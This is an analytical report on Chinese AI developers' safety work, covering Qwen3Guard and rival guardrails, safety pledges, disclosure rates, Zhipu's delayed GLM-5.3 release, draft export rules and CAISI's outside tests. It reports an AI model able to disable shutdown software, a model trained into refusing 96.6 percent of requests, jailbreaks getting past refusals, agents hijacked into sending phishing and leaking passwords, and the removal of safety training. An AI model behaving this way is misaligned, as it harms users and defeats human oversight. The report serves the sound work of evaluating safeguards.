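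Publications are a poor guide to how much safety work a company does, though. Publishing a new training algorithm brings a company prestige and recruits, while publishing details of its safety training could help attackers and might expose how it handles political questions. Companies must also do a lot of content-safety training to pass the filing tests, but they seldom describe it. In its last stage of training, V4.1-Flash learned from more than 40 specialised teacher models, one or more of which may have taught it to refuse harmful requests, but DeepSeek's chapter on post-training has no heading for harmful requests. The company printed the full formula for the thinking penalty but did not say how heavily the "repercussion" signal penalises an agent that wrecks its environment.

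## Which safety classifiers and datasets have they released?

Companies that publish little about how they train models to refuse have been more open about guardrail models, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is the best documented, and anyone may download it and use it commercially. The smallest version had 1.3 million downloads in one month of 2026, according to Qwen's model card, though many were probably repeat downloads by automated systems.

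### What goes in and what comes out

Qwen3Guard gives a user's question a safety label and identifies any type of harm it detects. When it classifies a reply, it also takes the question as input and indicates whether the reply was a refusal. The operator's own software then acts on the result, for example by passing the question on, hiding the reply or ending the conversation.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan, Huang et al., 2025) lists nine types of harm: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violations and jailbreaks. Weapons come under violence, and hacking under non-violent crime. Biological and chemical weapons have no separate category, so an operator can't use the labels to treat questions about pathogens more strictly than questions about knives.

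Alibaba also sells a hosted service, built on Qwen3Guard, that checks both the question and the reply. In an example from Alibaba Cloud, a customer asks for a plan to rob a bank and gets an error message about inappropriate output. The question apparently passed the first check, and the second stopped the reply.

### One question under two settings

Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Safe text is harmless in most situations, and unsafe text is harmful in most. Controversial text is text that some operators would allow and others would not. Operators can treat it as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting).

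Someone who asks how burglars pick front-door locks could be a burglar, a novelist or a worried homeowner. The labels below are invented, but they follow Qwen3Guard's definitions.

| Text | Label | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Controversial | Block | Pass to the main model |
| A reply on which locks are hardest to pick | Safe | Show | Show |
| A reply explaining in general how picking works | Controversial | Block | Show |
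| A reply with step-by-step instructions | Unsafe | Block | Block |

The strict setting blocks the homeowner's question before it reaches the main model, while the loose setting lets the question through and blocks the reply only if it contains full instructions. An operator could also apply the loose setting to questions and the strict one to replies, which would let the homeowner learn about better locks but not how picking works.

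Alibaba added the middle label because public test sets disagree about what is harmful. Developers usually report a classifier's results as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its alarms that are right) with recall (the share of harmful texts it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier that catches 90 percent of harmful texts, but whose alarms are false half the time, has an F1 of 64 percent. On Aegis, a test set with strict standards, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 91.4 percent in its strict setting and 76.0 percent in its loose one. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it scored 68.8 percent in the strict setting and 81.3 percent in the loose one.

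### Checking a reply as it appears

Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3Guard, each in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard-Gen classifies a whole text and generates its verdict as text. Qwen3Guard-Stream classifies each token as the main model produces it, because a classifier that waits for the whole reply may act only after the user has read something harmful. According to the Qwen team, Stream uses two small classifiers attached to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. It saves its earlier calculations, so it doesn't have to reprocess the reply for each new token.

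To train Stream, the developers needed to know at which token a reply became harmful. They cut harmful replies off after each token and had several language models finish them. They then looked for the first token where Gen classified at least 85 percent of the completed replies as unsafe or controversial and a larger Qwen model classified the fragment itself as unsafe. Without the second check, they would have labeled harmless openings as unsafe when the language models happened to finish them badly.

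Stream raises an alarm only when two tokens in a row look harmful. In about 86 percent of 813 test replies, its first alarm fell in the sentence that human annotators had chosen. Replies that included the main model's reasoning were harder, and Stream detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67 percent of them. In English, 128 tokens is roughly a paragraph, which is long enough to reveal a dangerous step. Stream's F1 scores averaged about two points lower than Gen's.

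### Who wrote and labelled the data

The Qwen team trained Gen on 1.19 million prompts and replies, about 27 percent of them in Chinese, 22 percent in English and 10 percent in Korean. The team used machine translation to add 15 languages. Alibaba advertises support for 119 languages and dialects, but for most of these the classifier must rely largely on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned.

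Language models wrote many of the prompts, starting from samples for each type of harm and from keywords such as "TNT". The team paired dangerous questions with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Models with safety training rarely write harmful replies, so the team generated these with base models, which have not gone through post-training.

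Several Qwen models voted on the labels for Qwen3Guard's training data, and the resulting safety labels had an F1 above 90 percent against a small set of human labels. To find controversial examples, the team split the data in half and trained a strict classifier and a lenient one on each half. If the two disagreed about an example in the other half, the team labelled it controversial. The controversial label therefore mostly reflects disagreement between classifiers, and people may disagree about different examples. Because Qwen models wrote, labelled and corrected much of the data, Qwen3Guard may also have learned their systematic errors.

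Alibaba has published two of its test sets. One contains hand-labelled reasoning and replies from reasoning models, and the other contains replies in which people marked the first harmful sentence. Alibaba has not published the training data.

Alibaba's security researchers also helped create S-Eval, a safety test that covers 28 types of harm. According to *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, Alibaba trained an earlier guardrail called Octopus on Chinese and English material from S-Eval. Most of S-Eval's categories, such as cyberbullying, malicious code and child abuse, would look familiar to a Western developer. Others have definitions that reflect Chinese law and official concerns. For example, economic crimes include "illegal fundraising", and social disruption includes incitement to "illegal assemblies".

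Much Chinese-language safety data was translated from English. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a rival open guardrail, released 97,000 Chinese samples translated from five existing datasets. The Qwen team tested Qwen3Guard in Chinese partly on translated data, including a version of BeaverTails, a university dataset. Such tests can show whether a classifier understands Chinese, but they are unlikely to include scams, slang or political allusions particular to China.

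### How good are the scores?

Zhao and colleagues reported that Qwen3Guard beat earlier guardrails in English, Chinese and other languages. But their averages use whichever setting did better on each benchmark. An operator can't choose this way, because nobody knows in advance which setting will suit the next message. The table shows the average F1 of the 8-billion-parameter Gen model when the setting is the same on every benchmark.

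| Texts | Strict | Loose | Alibaba's average | Best rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| English replies | 83.6 | 82.4 | 83.9 | 79.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 81.5 | 78.6 | 85.1 | 68.4 |
| Chinese replies | 85.9 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 63.0 |

With either setting fixed, Qwen3Guard falls slightly behind PolyGuard on English prompts but keeps its lead on English replies. PolyGuard is a classifier from Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2.

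Qwen3Guard's large lead on Chinese prompts comes mostly from PolST, Alibaba's own test of politically sensitive content. Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 percent on PolST prompts in the strict setting, while the foreign guardrails scored between 5.7 and 48.3 percent. Without PolST, Qwen3Guard averages 78.0 percent on Chinese prompts in the strict setting and 81.8 percent in the loose one, compared with 78.5 percent for PolyGuard.

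### Where the political categories are

Qwen3Guard's public list of unsafe content includes "politically sensitive topics", but this category covers only deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or harm society. Under this definition, a truthful account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests would count as safe.

Alibaba's paid service goes much further. Its documentation lists politics, along with pornography and violence, as a "baseline" violation, and has separate labels for political figures, political entities, politically sensitive people and prompts that seek political content. It also has labels for Buddhism, Taoism, Christianity, Islam and Hinduism, which apparently can apply to any text about those religions. Customers can switch off most labels but not certain "red-line" ones, which the documentation does not identify.

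The downloadable version may also apply more political rules than its definition suggests. Foreign guardrails may have done badly on PolST because they have no category for political falsehoods, or because PolST counts truthful criticism of the government as harmful. Alibaba hasn't released PolST, so outsiders can't check its labels. But they can give the downloaded classifier true statements on forbidden subjects and see how it labels them.

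### Other companies' guardrails

Within months of Qwen3Guard's release, Alibaba's AAIG laboratory released a competing classifier. The classifier, described in *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses S-Eval's 28 categories. It has no general political category, but its extremism categories include calls to overthrow "established systems".

YuFeng-XGuard first produces a single token that stands for "safe" or for one type of harm, along with a probability. Operators can set a different threshold for each type. For example, an operator might block a question about weapons at a 30 percent probability of harm, but an insult only at 80 percent. The classifier can then write an explanation, which operators can skip to save time.

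Operators of the larger model can also add or change rules without retraining it. When Lin and colleagues gave it a shop's rule against selling certain goods, including hunting tools, it flagged, with 67 percent confidence, a request to advertise a mousetrap that could catch weasels. In a test of new rules like this one, 99 percent of its alarms were right, but only 65 percent were right when the researchers broadened or narrowed existing categories. A company could use the same feature to add political rules that the public list lacks.

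In AAIG's tests, the larger YuFeng-XGuard averaged 82.8 percent on prompts, compared with 78.1 for the better setting of Qwen3Guard's largest version. On replies it averaged 85.7 percent, compared with 83.6. But the benchmarks included S-Eval, and AAIG had also used S-Eval data for training. When the S-Eval scores are excluded, Qwen3Guard in the loose setting averages 85.9 percent on replies, compared with 84.9 for YuFeng-XGuard.

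Ant Group has released guardrails for other kinds of input. inclusionAI's *SingGuard* handles images as well as text and adapts to the operator's own policy. Ant Group (2026) announced SingGuard-NSFA in July, which is meant to protect AI agents from prompt injection and similar attacks. A classifier trained on chatbot replies may miss harm that an agent does through its actions if all of its text is polite.

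Baidu sells its guardrail to businesses. BestHub's *How Baidu’s Large‑Model Security Guard Won Vivo’s Top Security Partner Award*, a promotional article, describes a "red-line knowledge base" and a model trained specifically to answer sensitive questions. The product also rewrites messages from long conversations before checking them. This presumably helps with follow-up questions such as "how do I make it?", which look harmless without the earlier messages.

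Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard is a software scanner, not a safety classifier. *PGuard* (November 2026), a paper on a new guardrail, compares separate guardrails including Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, but none from Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu or Ant. Its use of Qwen3Guard, by then more than a year old, suggests that Alibaba had not released an open successor.

### False alarms and other languages

Outside researchers often use Qwen3Guard as a baseline, and the setting they choose can affect how it ranks. The PGuard paper tested Qwen3Guard only on its strict setting but adjusted its own classifier's thresholds on sample data. This probably made Qwen3Guard look more prone to false alarms than it would with a setting chosen for the task.

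AAIG's comparison has some of the most detailed figures on false alarms, but it isn't independent, since AAIG was promoting its own classifier, YuFeng-XGuard. On a benchmark made up largely of harmless prompts that look dangerous, Qwen3Guard's largest version scored 10.0 percent in the strict setting and 21.5 percent in the loose one. If it caught every harmful prompt, a score of 10 percent means that only about one in 19 of its alarms was correct. The share of correct alarms would be much higher in ordinary use, where fewer harmless prompts look dangerous. Foreign guardrails did no better overall, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scoring 5.8 percent. YuFeng-XGuard scored 41.9 percent.

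Loosening Qwen3Guard's setting to avoid false alarms can lower its score much more in other languages than in English. On a test of toxic prompts, switching from the strict setting to the loose one lowered its score from 92.1 percent to 74.8 in English and its average from 83.9 to 43.9 across 30 less prominent languages. An operator who tried the loose setting only in English could easily miss the larger drop.

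*TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for Taiwan, notes that Mandarin prompts make up only about 9 percent (roughly 107,000) of Qwen3Guard's training examples. Chinese usage differs between Taiwan and the mainland, but Alibaba's breakdown of the data does not separate the two.

Errors in Qwen3Guard can also affect assessments of other models. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Gen as a judge. Less than 5 percent of the classifier's training data was in Arabic. If it misclassifies responses in a dialect, the tested model may appear safer or less safe than it is.

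### Once the weights are public

Open guardrails are useful to businesses that want to behave responsibly, although people who download the main model can leave the guardrail out. For example, a small company that builds a chatbot on Qwen can cheaply add the 0.6-billion-parameter classifier.

Attackers can download Qwen3Guard too, and try different wordings on their own copy until one gets through. Zhao and colleagues warn that paraphrasing or disguising a request may defeat it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) lists overconfidence under jailbreaks and trouble with unfamiliar data among the known faults of guardrails.

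A developer can also use a guardrail during training to make the main model itself safer. The Qwen team tried this on a small model, Qwen3-4B. It first rewarded the model only when Qwen3Guard judged both its reasoning and its answer safe. After this training, another classifier, WildGuard, rated every answer safe, but the model refused 96.6 percent of requests.

The team then added a score for helpfulness, H, from a separate reward model:

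- If the reasoning or the answer was unsafe, the reward was −10 or H, whichever was lower.
- If the model refused, the reward was −5 or H, whichever was lower.
- Otherwise, the reward was H.

A harmful answer with a helpfulness score of 3 therefore got −10, and a refusal with the same score got −5. After this training, the model refused only 5.3 percent of requests. WildGuard rated 98.1 percent of its answers safe, up from 64.7 percent before any safety training of this kind, while a larger Qwen model rated 86.5 percent safe. These results are for answers without written reasoning. With reasoning switched on, the model's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, fell from 55.9 to 51.2 percent after the training.

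People who have the weights can also undo this kind of training. Some of the harmful replies that AAIG used to train YuFeng-XGuard came from "abliterated" copies of Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight models, meaning copies whose safety training someone had removed.

Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models and track their spread. According to AI Safety in China, they do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capabilities could change this. They want a permanent centre to assess open models, and a system that grades models by how capable they are and how widely they could spread. Assessment would be most useful before release, while the company can still withhold the weights.

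## What do they test and disclose before releasing a model?

Before a company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to test the chatbot's answers. The results go to the regulator, and the content rules don't require any tests for frontier risks. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what the companies choose to publish and on the many promises they have made since 2024.

### The promises

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds in advance for the severe risks it would not tolerate. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it would keep its models below those thresholds. If a company couldn't do so for a model, it agreed not to develop or release that model.

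Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, issued the broader Chinese pledge in December 2024.

| Pledge | Chinese signatories | Main promises |
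|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Zhipu; later MiniMax and 01.AI | Set thresholds for severe risks; publish a safety framework |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax | Fund safety teams; red-team models; secure data and infrastructure; allow outside oversight; research frontier safety |
| Renewal, July 2025 | DeepSeek absent | Much the same, with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation |
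| Agent-safety commitments, February 2026 | 13 companies | Make AI agents safer |

China's December pledge shares some wording with the Seoul pledge, which Singer thinks inspired it. The main difference is that a Seoul signatory has to set red lines, or points at which it would stop, while a signatory of the Chinese pledge promises to look for risks and reduce them. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI. The Chinese pledge does mention safety measures for open-source projects, which matter more in China than in the United States because so many Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

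To follow up on the December pledge, CAICT asked the signatories to report by March 15, 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. CAICT also pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged them to share their own methods of judging risk. Companies could comply without publishing anything.

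The Seoul promise is easier to check because it calls for a public safety framework. In October 2025, after the Paris deadline had passed, AI Frontiers found that no Chinese signatory had kept the promise. Shanghai AI Laboratory released a framework that year, but it is a state laboratory, not one of the companies. One developer described a framework to China Chatbot, but that framework was internal.

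There is even less information about the agent-safety pledge. AI Safety in China mentions it as part of the alliance's longer-running work on agents, which also includes industry standards and tests of cloud platforms.

None of these pledges is enforceable, but they may preview rules that signatories will later have to follow. Singer notes that working groups of the same alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

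### How often companies publish results

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. The count covered 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The figures below come from a Reuters report on the count, as summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

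| Disclosure | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, published at any time | 31 | 3.6% |
| A safety result for that model, published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

SemiAnalysis counted a published result only if it came from a safety evaluation and matched a specific model. For 13 releases, the company disclosed something about safety but no result that SemiAnalysis could tie to the model. Of the 31 results it counted, 22 appeared only after launch. For an open-weight model, a result that arrives after launch can still help businesses decide whether to use the model, but it can't inform the decision to release it.

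The definition requires only that a result exist, regardless of which risk it covers. A score for refusing rude requests could apparently count as much as a test of whether a model helps with pathogens, so fewer than 31 releases may have a published frontier-safety result.

Two features of the count make the companies look worse than they are. First, it can't include private tests, as Reuters acknowledges. The companies certainly ran some, at least the content tests that a full filing requires. The 813 releases without a disclosure are therefore much stronger evidence of secrecy than of neglected testing.

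Second, the total includes many variants of the same models. Alibaba released six versions of Qwen3Guard alone, and a company that tests the largest model in a family may see little point in publishing separate results for the smaller ones. This also makes it hard to compare start-ups with large companies. A start-up that released one model and published a safety result for it would score 100 percent. A large internet company that did the same for its flagship but also released 15 smaller versions without results would score about 6 percent, even though both had published a result for their most powerful model. The 3.6 percent figure for all nine companies mostly reflects the disclosure practices of those that released the most models.

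The finding would hold even if most releases were variants of existing models. If only one release in ten were a new model, there would be about 86 new models. Even if all nine results available at launch were for those models, roughly nine in ten of them would still have launched without one.

### DeepSeek's late safety report

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025. Its detailed safety evaluation appeared in September, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers had added more detail on safety in response to referees' comments. For the eight months in between, anyone deciding whether to build on R1 lacked DeepSeek's own account of the model's weaknesses.

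DeepSeek's evaluation of R1 was fairly thorough for content safety. It compared R1 with American and Chinese rivals on public safety benchmarks. It then tested with its own questions, in dozens of languages and under jailbreaks. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the risk-control system from its own service, which checks each user's message against a keyword list and sends suspicious conversations to another DeepSeek model for judgement.

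R1 alone performed about as well as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. It did much better with the risk-control system, which people who downloaded R1 did not get. DeepSeek advised them to build a similar system, but by then many had been running R1 for months.

None of these tests was a dangerous-capability evaluation, which matters more for an open model because users can remove its refusals.

DeepSeek's September 2026 report on V4.1-Flash comes closer to such an evaluation. It includes the model's scores for exploiting software flaws, which led DeepSeek to urge responsible use. A month later, a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

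### Zhipu's two-week delay

On August 14, 2026, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

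Zhipu tested GLM-5.3 on several cybersecurity benchmarks. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, according to ChinaTechNews's *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). But GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 at turning a flaw into a working attack. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 78.0 percent for Mythos 5, according to news.baeke.info (2026). On ExploitGym it completed 105 tasks in two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2 and 181 for Mythos 5.

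In its model card for GLM-5.3, Zhipu calls this cyber ability "emergent" and says that it "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded post-training. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. "Emergent" is therefore a generous description, since the company must have expected the ability to improve, even if the speed surprised it.

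Zhipu also tried the model on real software, working with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security teams that included Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. After expert review, they counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. The oldest dated from 1981. Zhipu set up a public ledger to track these flaws and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

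During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model's most sensitive exploit features. Zhipu added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is included in the released weights, and Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

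Two weeks was enough time to improve the refusals and get a second opinion from the partners, but not to fix the software. At the time of the announcement, 53 of the 2,436 flaws were public and the other 2,383 were under embargo. Security researchers commonly give a maintainer 90 days to fix a single flaw. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 at the end of August could use it on the same projects while many of those flaws were probably still unfixed.

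Zhipu also announced how long the delay would last before it had finished the safety evaluation. This suggests that it meant to use the evaluation to strengthen the model, not to decide whether to publish it. The kind of safety framework Zhipu promised in Seoul would have stated beforehand which cyber results called for a delay and which ruled out publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for lasting access to their strongest cyber models.

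One argument for publishing anyway is that defenders often need to do things that look like attacks, and they can't always wait for a company in another country to approve them. Axios reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after guardrails on American models had blocked its requests. But this argument supports giving defenders a head start, and a longer delay before publication would have given them a bigger one.

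### Moonshot's release and later restrictions

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, a month before Zhipu's announcement. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and within a day of its launch it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known leaderboard for web-interface coding, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27 and did so that month.

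Moonshot waited nearly as long as Zhipu between launching its model, K3, and releasing the weights. If Wagner was right that Zhipu's delay was the first with a public safety justification, Moonshot had offered none for its own. Moonshot had a strong commercial reason to publish the weights soon. Scientific American reported that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own machines.

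Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 compared the model with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's under red-teaming for harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. But the best-known evidence on K3's cyber risks came from the British and American government testers who found that it helped with offensive operations without refusing.

By late October Moonshot had curbed offensive cyber uses of Kimi, according to Concordia AI. It had published K3's weights about three months earlier. New restrictions can change Moonshot's own service and how it trains its next model, but not the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded. Zhipu added its safeguards before releasing the weights, so attackers at least needed some effort to remove the model's refusals.

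### Limits on sending weights abroad

Meanwhile, officials were discussing whether to make some of these decisions for the companies. From June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to China's strongest models, both open and closed. The state planning agency, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu also took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable models inside China.

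Reuters revealed the talks on July 7. Ten days later, President Xi gave a speech calling for both more open source and stronger control of AI's risks. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, took this as a sign that Beijing wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggested that grading models by risk could be a compromise.

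On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published draft changes to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft covers 23 AI technologies. The main items for model developers, as 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes them, are these:

| | Export banned | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category | Trained on "important data"; or at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking |
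| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Agents above set marks, such as planning tasks of 20 or more steps with high success rates |
| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. In practice the draft would change little for most of these models, because it exempts technology that is already public, including published weights. Ernie 5.0 is closed, so the exemption would not cover it.

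A company that wants to publish a new model above the thresholds would get an automatic licence, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs without a licence. In the meantime, companies have to register before they export. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22, and both went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, the account reported. ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not open a new market for DeepSeek.

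Yuyuan Tantian also argues that openness helps safety. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so universities and governments can look for dangers the developer missed once the weights are public. This is true, and outside testers have relied on it. But they start testing after the release, too late for a bad result to prevent it.

The draft would give Beijing a checkpoint that depends on a model's size and ability, which the content rules lack. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as California's. But the model thresholds measure a model's value more than its danger. 荣智慧 traces the policy partly to Manus, an agent start-up that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Chinese authorities blocked the deal. On that account, officials mainly want to keep Chinese technology out of foreign hands.

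The draft cyber items come closer to a safety rule. They seem to be written for specialised tools, whereas GLM-5.3 is a general model that also finds vulnerabilities, so it isn't clear whether such a model would need a licence under them. If it did, Zhipu's next delay might depend on an official's decision as well as its own, though an automatic licence for open-source releases might make the official's decision very quick.

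Columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so. To use that power for safety, officials would need to know which models are dangerous. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, officials will misjudge some models, and that an open model that passes a badly designed test will spread around the world. Registration gives the ministries notice of a coming release, but the published accounts of the draft don't mention any duty to submit safety results with it.

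## How do their models' safeguards perform in outside tests?

The companies publish few safety results, so most of the evidence about their safeguards comes from outside testers. In these tests, Chinese models have usually been easier to misuse than the leading closed American models, particularly for biology questions and hacking. But results differ a lot between companies, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did well in some tests of a kind that DeepSeek's models had failed.

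### What a model can do and what it refuses to do

Testers can measure whether a model is able to do something dangerous, such as break into a computer, or whether it refuses when asked. Either result can mislead without the other. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, attempted the hacking tasks that British and American government testers gave it, but it never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. Its failure to refuse would matter more if it were better at hacking. A highly capable model can still be dangerous even if it refuses, because people can get past its refusals or train them away.

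Testers have to set up a model differently to measure its capabilities than to measure its safeguards. If a model refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the refusal counts as a failure in a capability test, even though the model may be able to write one. The US testing body CAISI therefore turned off the developers' outer filters when it measured American models' capabilities, and turned them back on to test the safeguards. It never removed the refusals that models learned in training, so its capability scores may be a little low for models that refuse often.

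### CAISI's reports

CAISI has published five reports on Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article that argues for American restrictions on those models. Only two include a dedicated test of how the models respond to harmful requests.

| Published | Model | Cyber capability | Harmful requests tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best American model solved over 20% more tasks | Yes |
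| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% on CVE-Bench, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5 | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 32% of a set of hard hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 | No |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older | Yes |
| July 2026, with the UK AI Security Institute | Kimi K3 | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best American models | Only during hacking tasks |

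To compare models that took different tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results, then converts them to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

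CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested a gap of about two months. The eight-month figure is probably better, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public ones that DeepSeek couldn't have trained for. However, the figure covers science, mathematics and programming as well as hacking, and it doesn't measure how often the model refuses.

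The 2025 report on DeepSeek contains the worst safeguard results in the series. CAISI found that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on frontier American models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords. One DeepSeek model helped with every request about hacking and online scams, according to Just Security.

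### GLM-5.2's mixed results

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in much more detail, and its report of July 2026 is the best single source on a Chinese model's safeguards.

| Question | Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Can it build an exploit? | 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser | 21.4% of possible points; GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2% |
| Does it refuse openly malicious hacking requests? | 30 requests, alone and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them, even with the jailbreak |
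| Does it refuse to develop exploits? | 10 tasks of up to 300 steps each | Never refused |
| Does it refuse sensitive biology questions? | A private set of questions | Answered more than the American models, but fewer than other Chinese models |
| Can an attacker hijack it? | 31 public attacks on an agent with access to email, a calendar and documents | Never hijacked |

GLM-5.2 could identify requests from people who sounded like criminals, but it didn't treat exploit development itself as dangerous. Exploit development has legitimate defensive uses, but the model's refusals gave little protection in the area where it was strongest. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at release.

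The biology result is harder to interpret because CAISI's graders recorded whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A model could do badly on this test by giving detailed but incorrect answers that wouldn't help anyone make a pathogen. However, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, about the same as Opus 4.8, so it is unlikely that most of its answers were useless.

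The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers on hacking and biology less detailed, so a test that counted only refusals would overstate how useful they were to an attacker. In a harder hijacking test, software kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. That test used only one type of attack, so it is weaker evidence than the results from the 31 public attacks.

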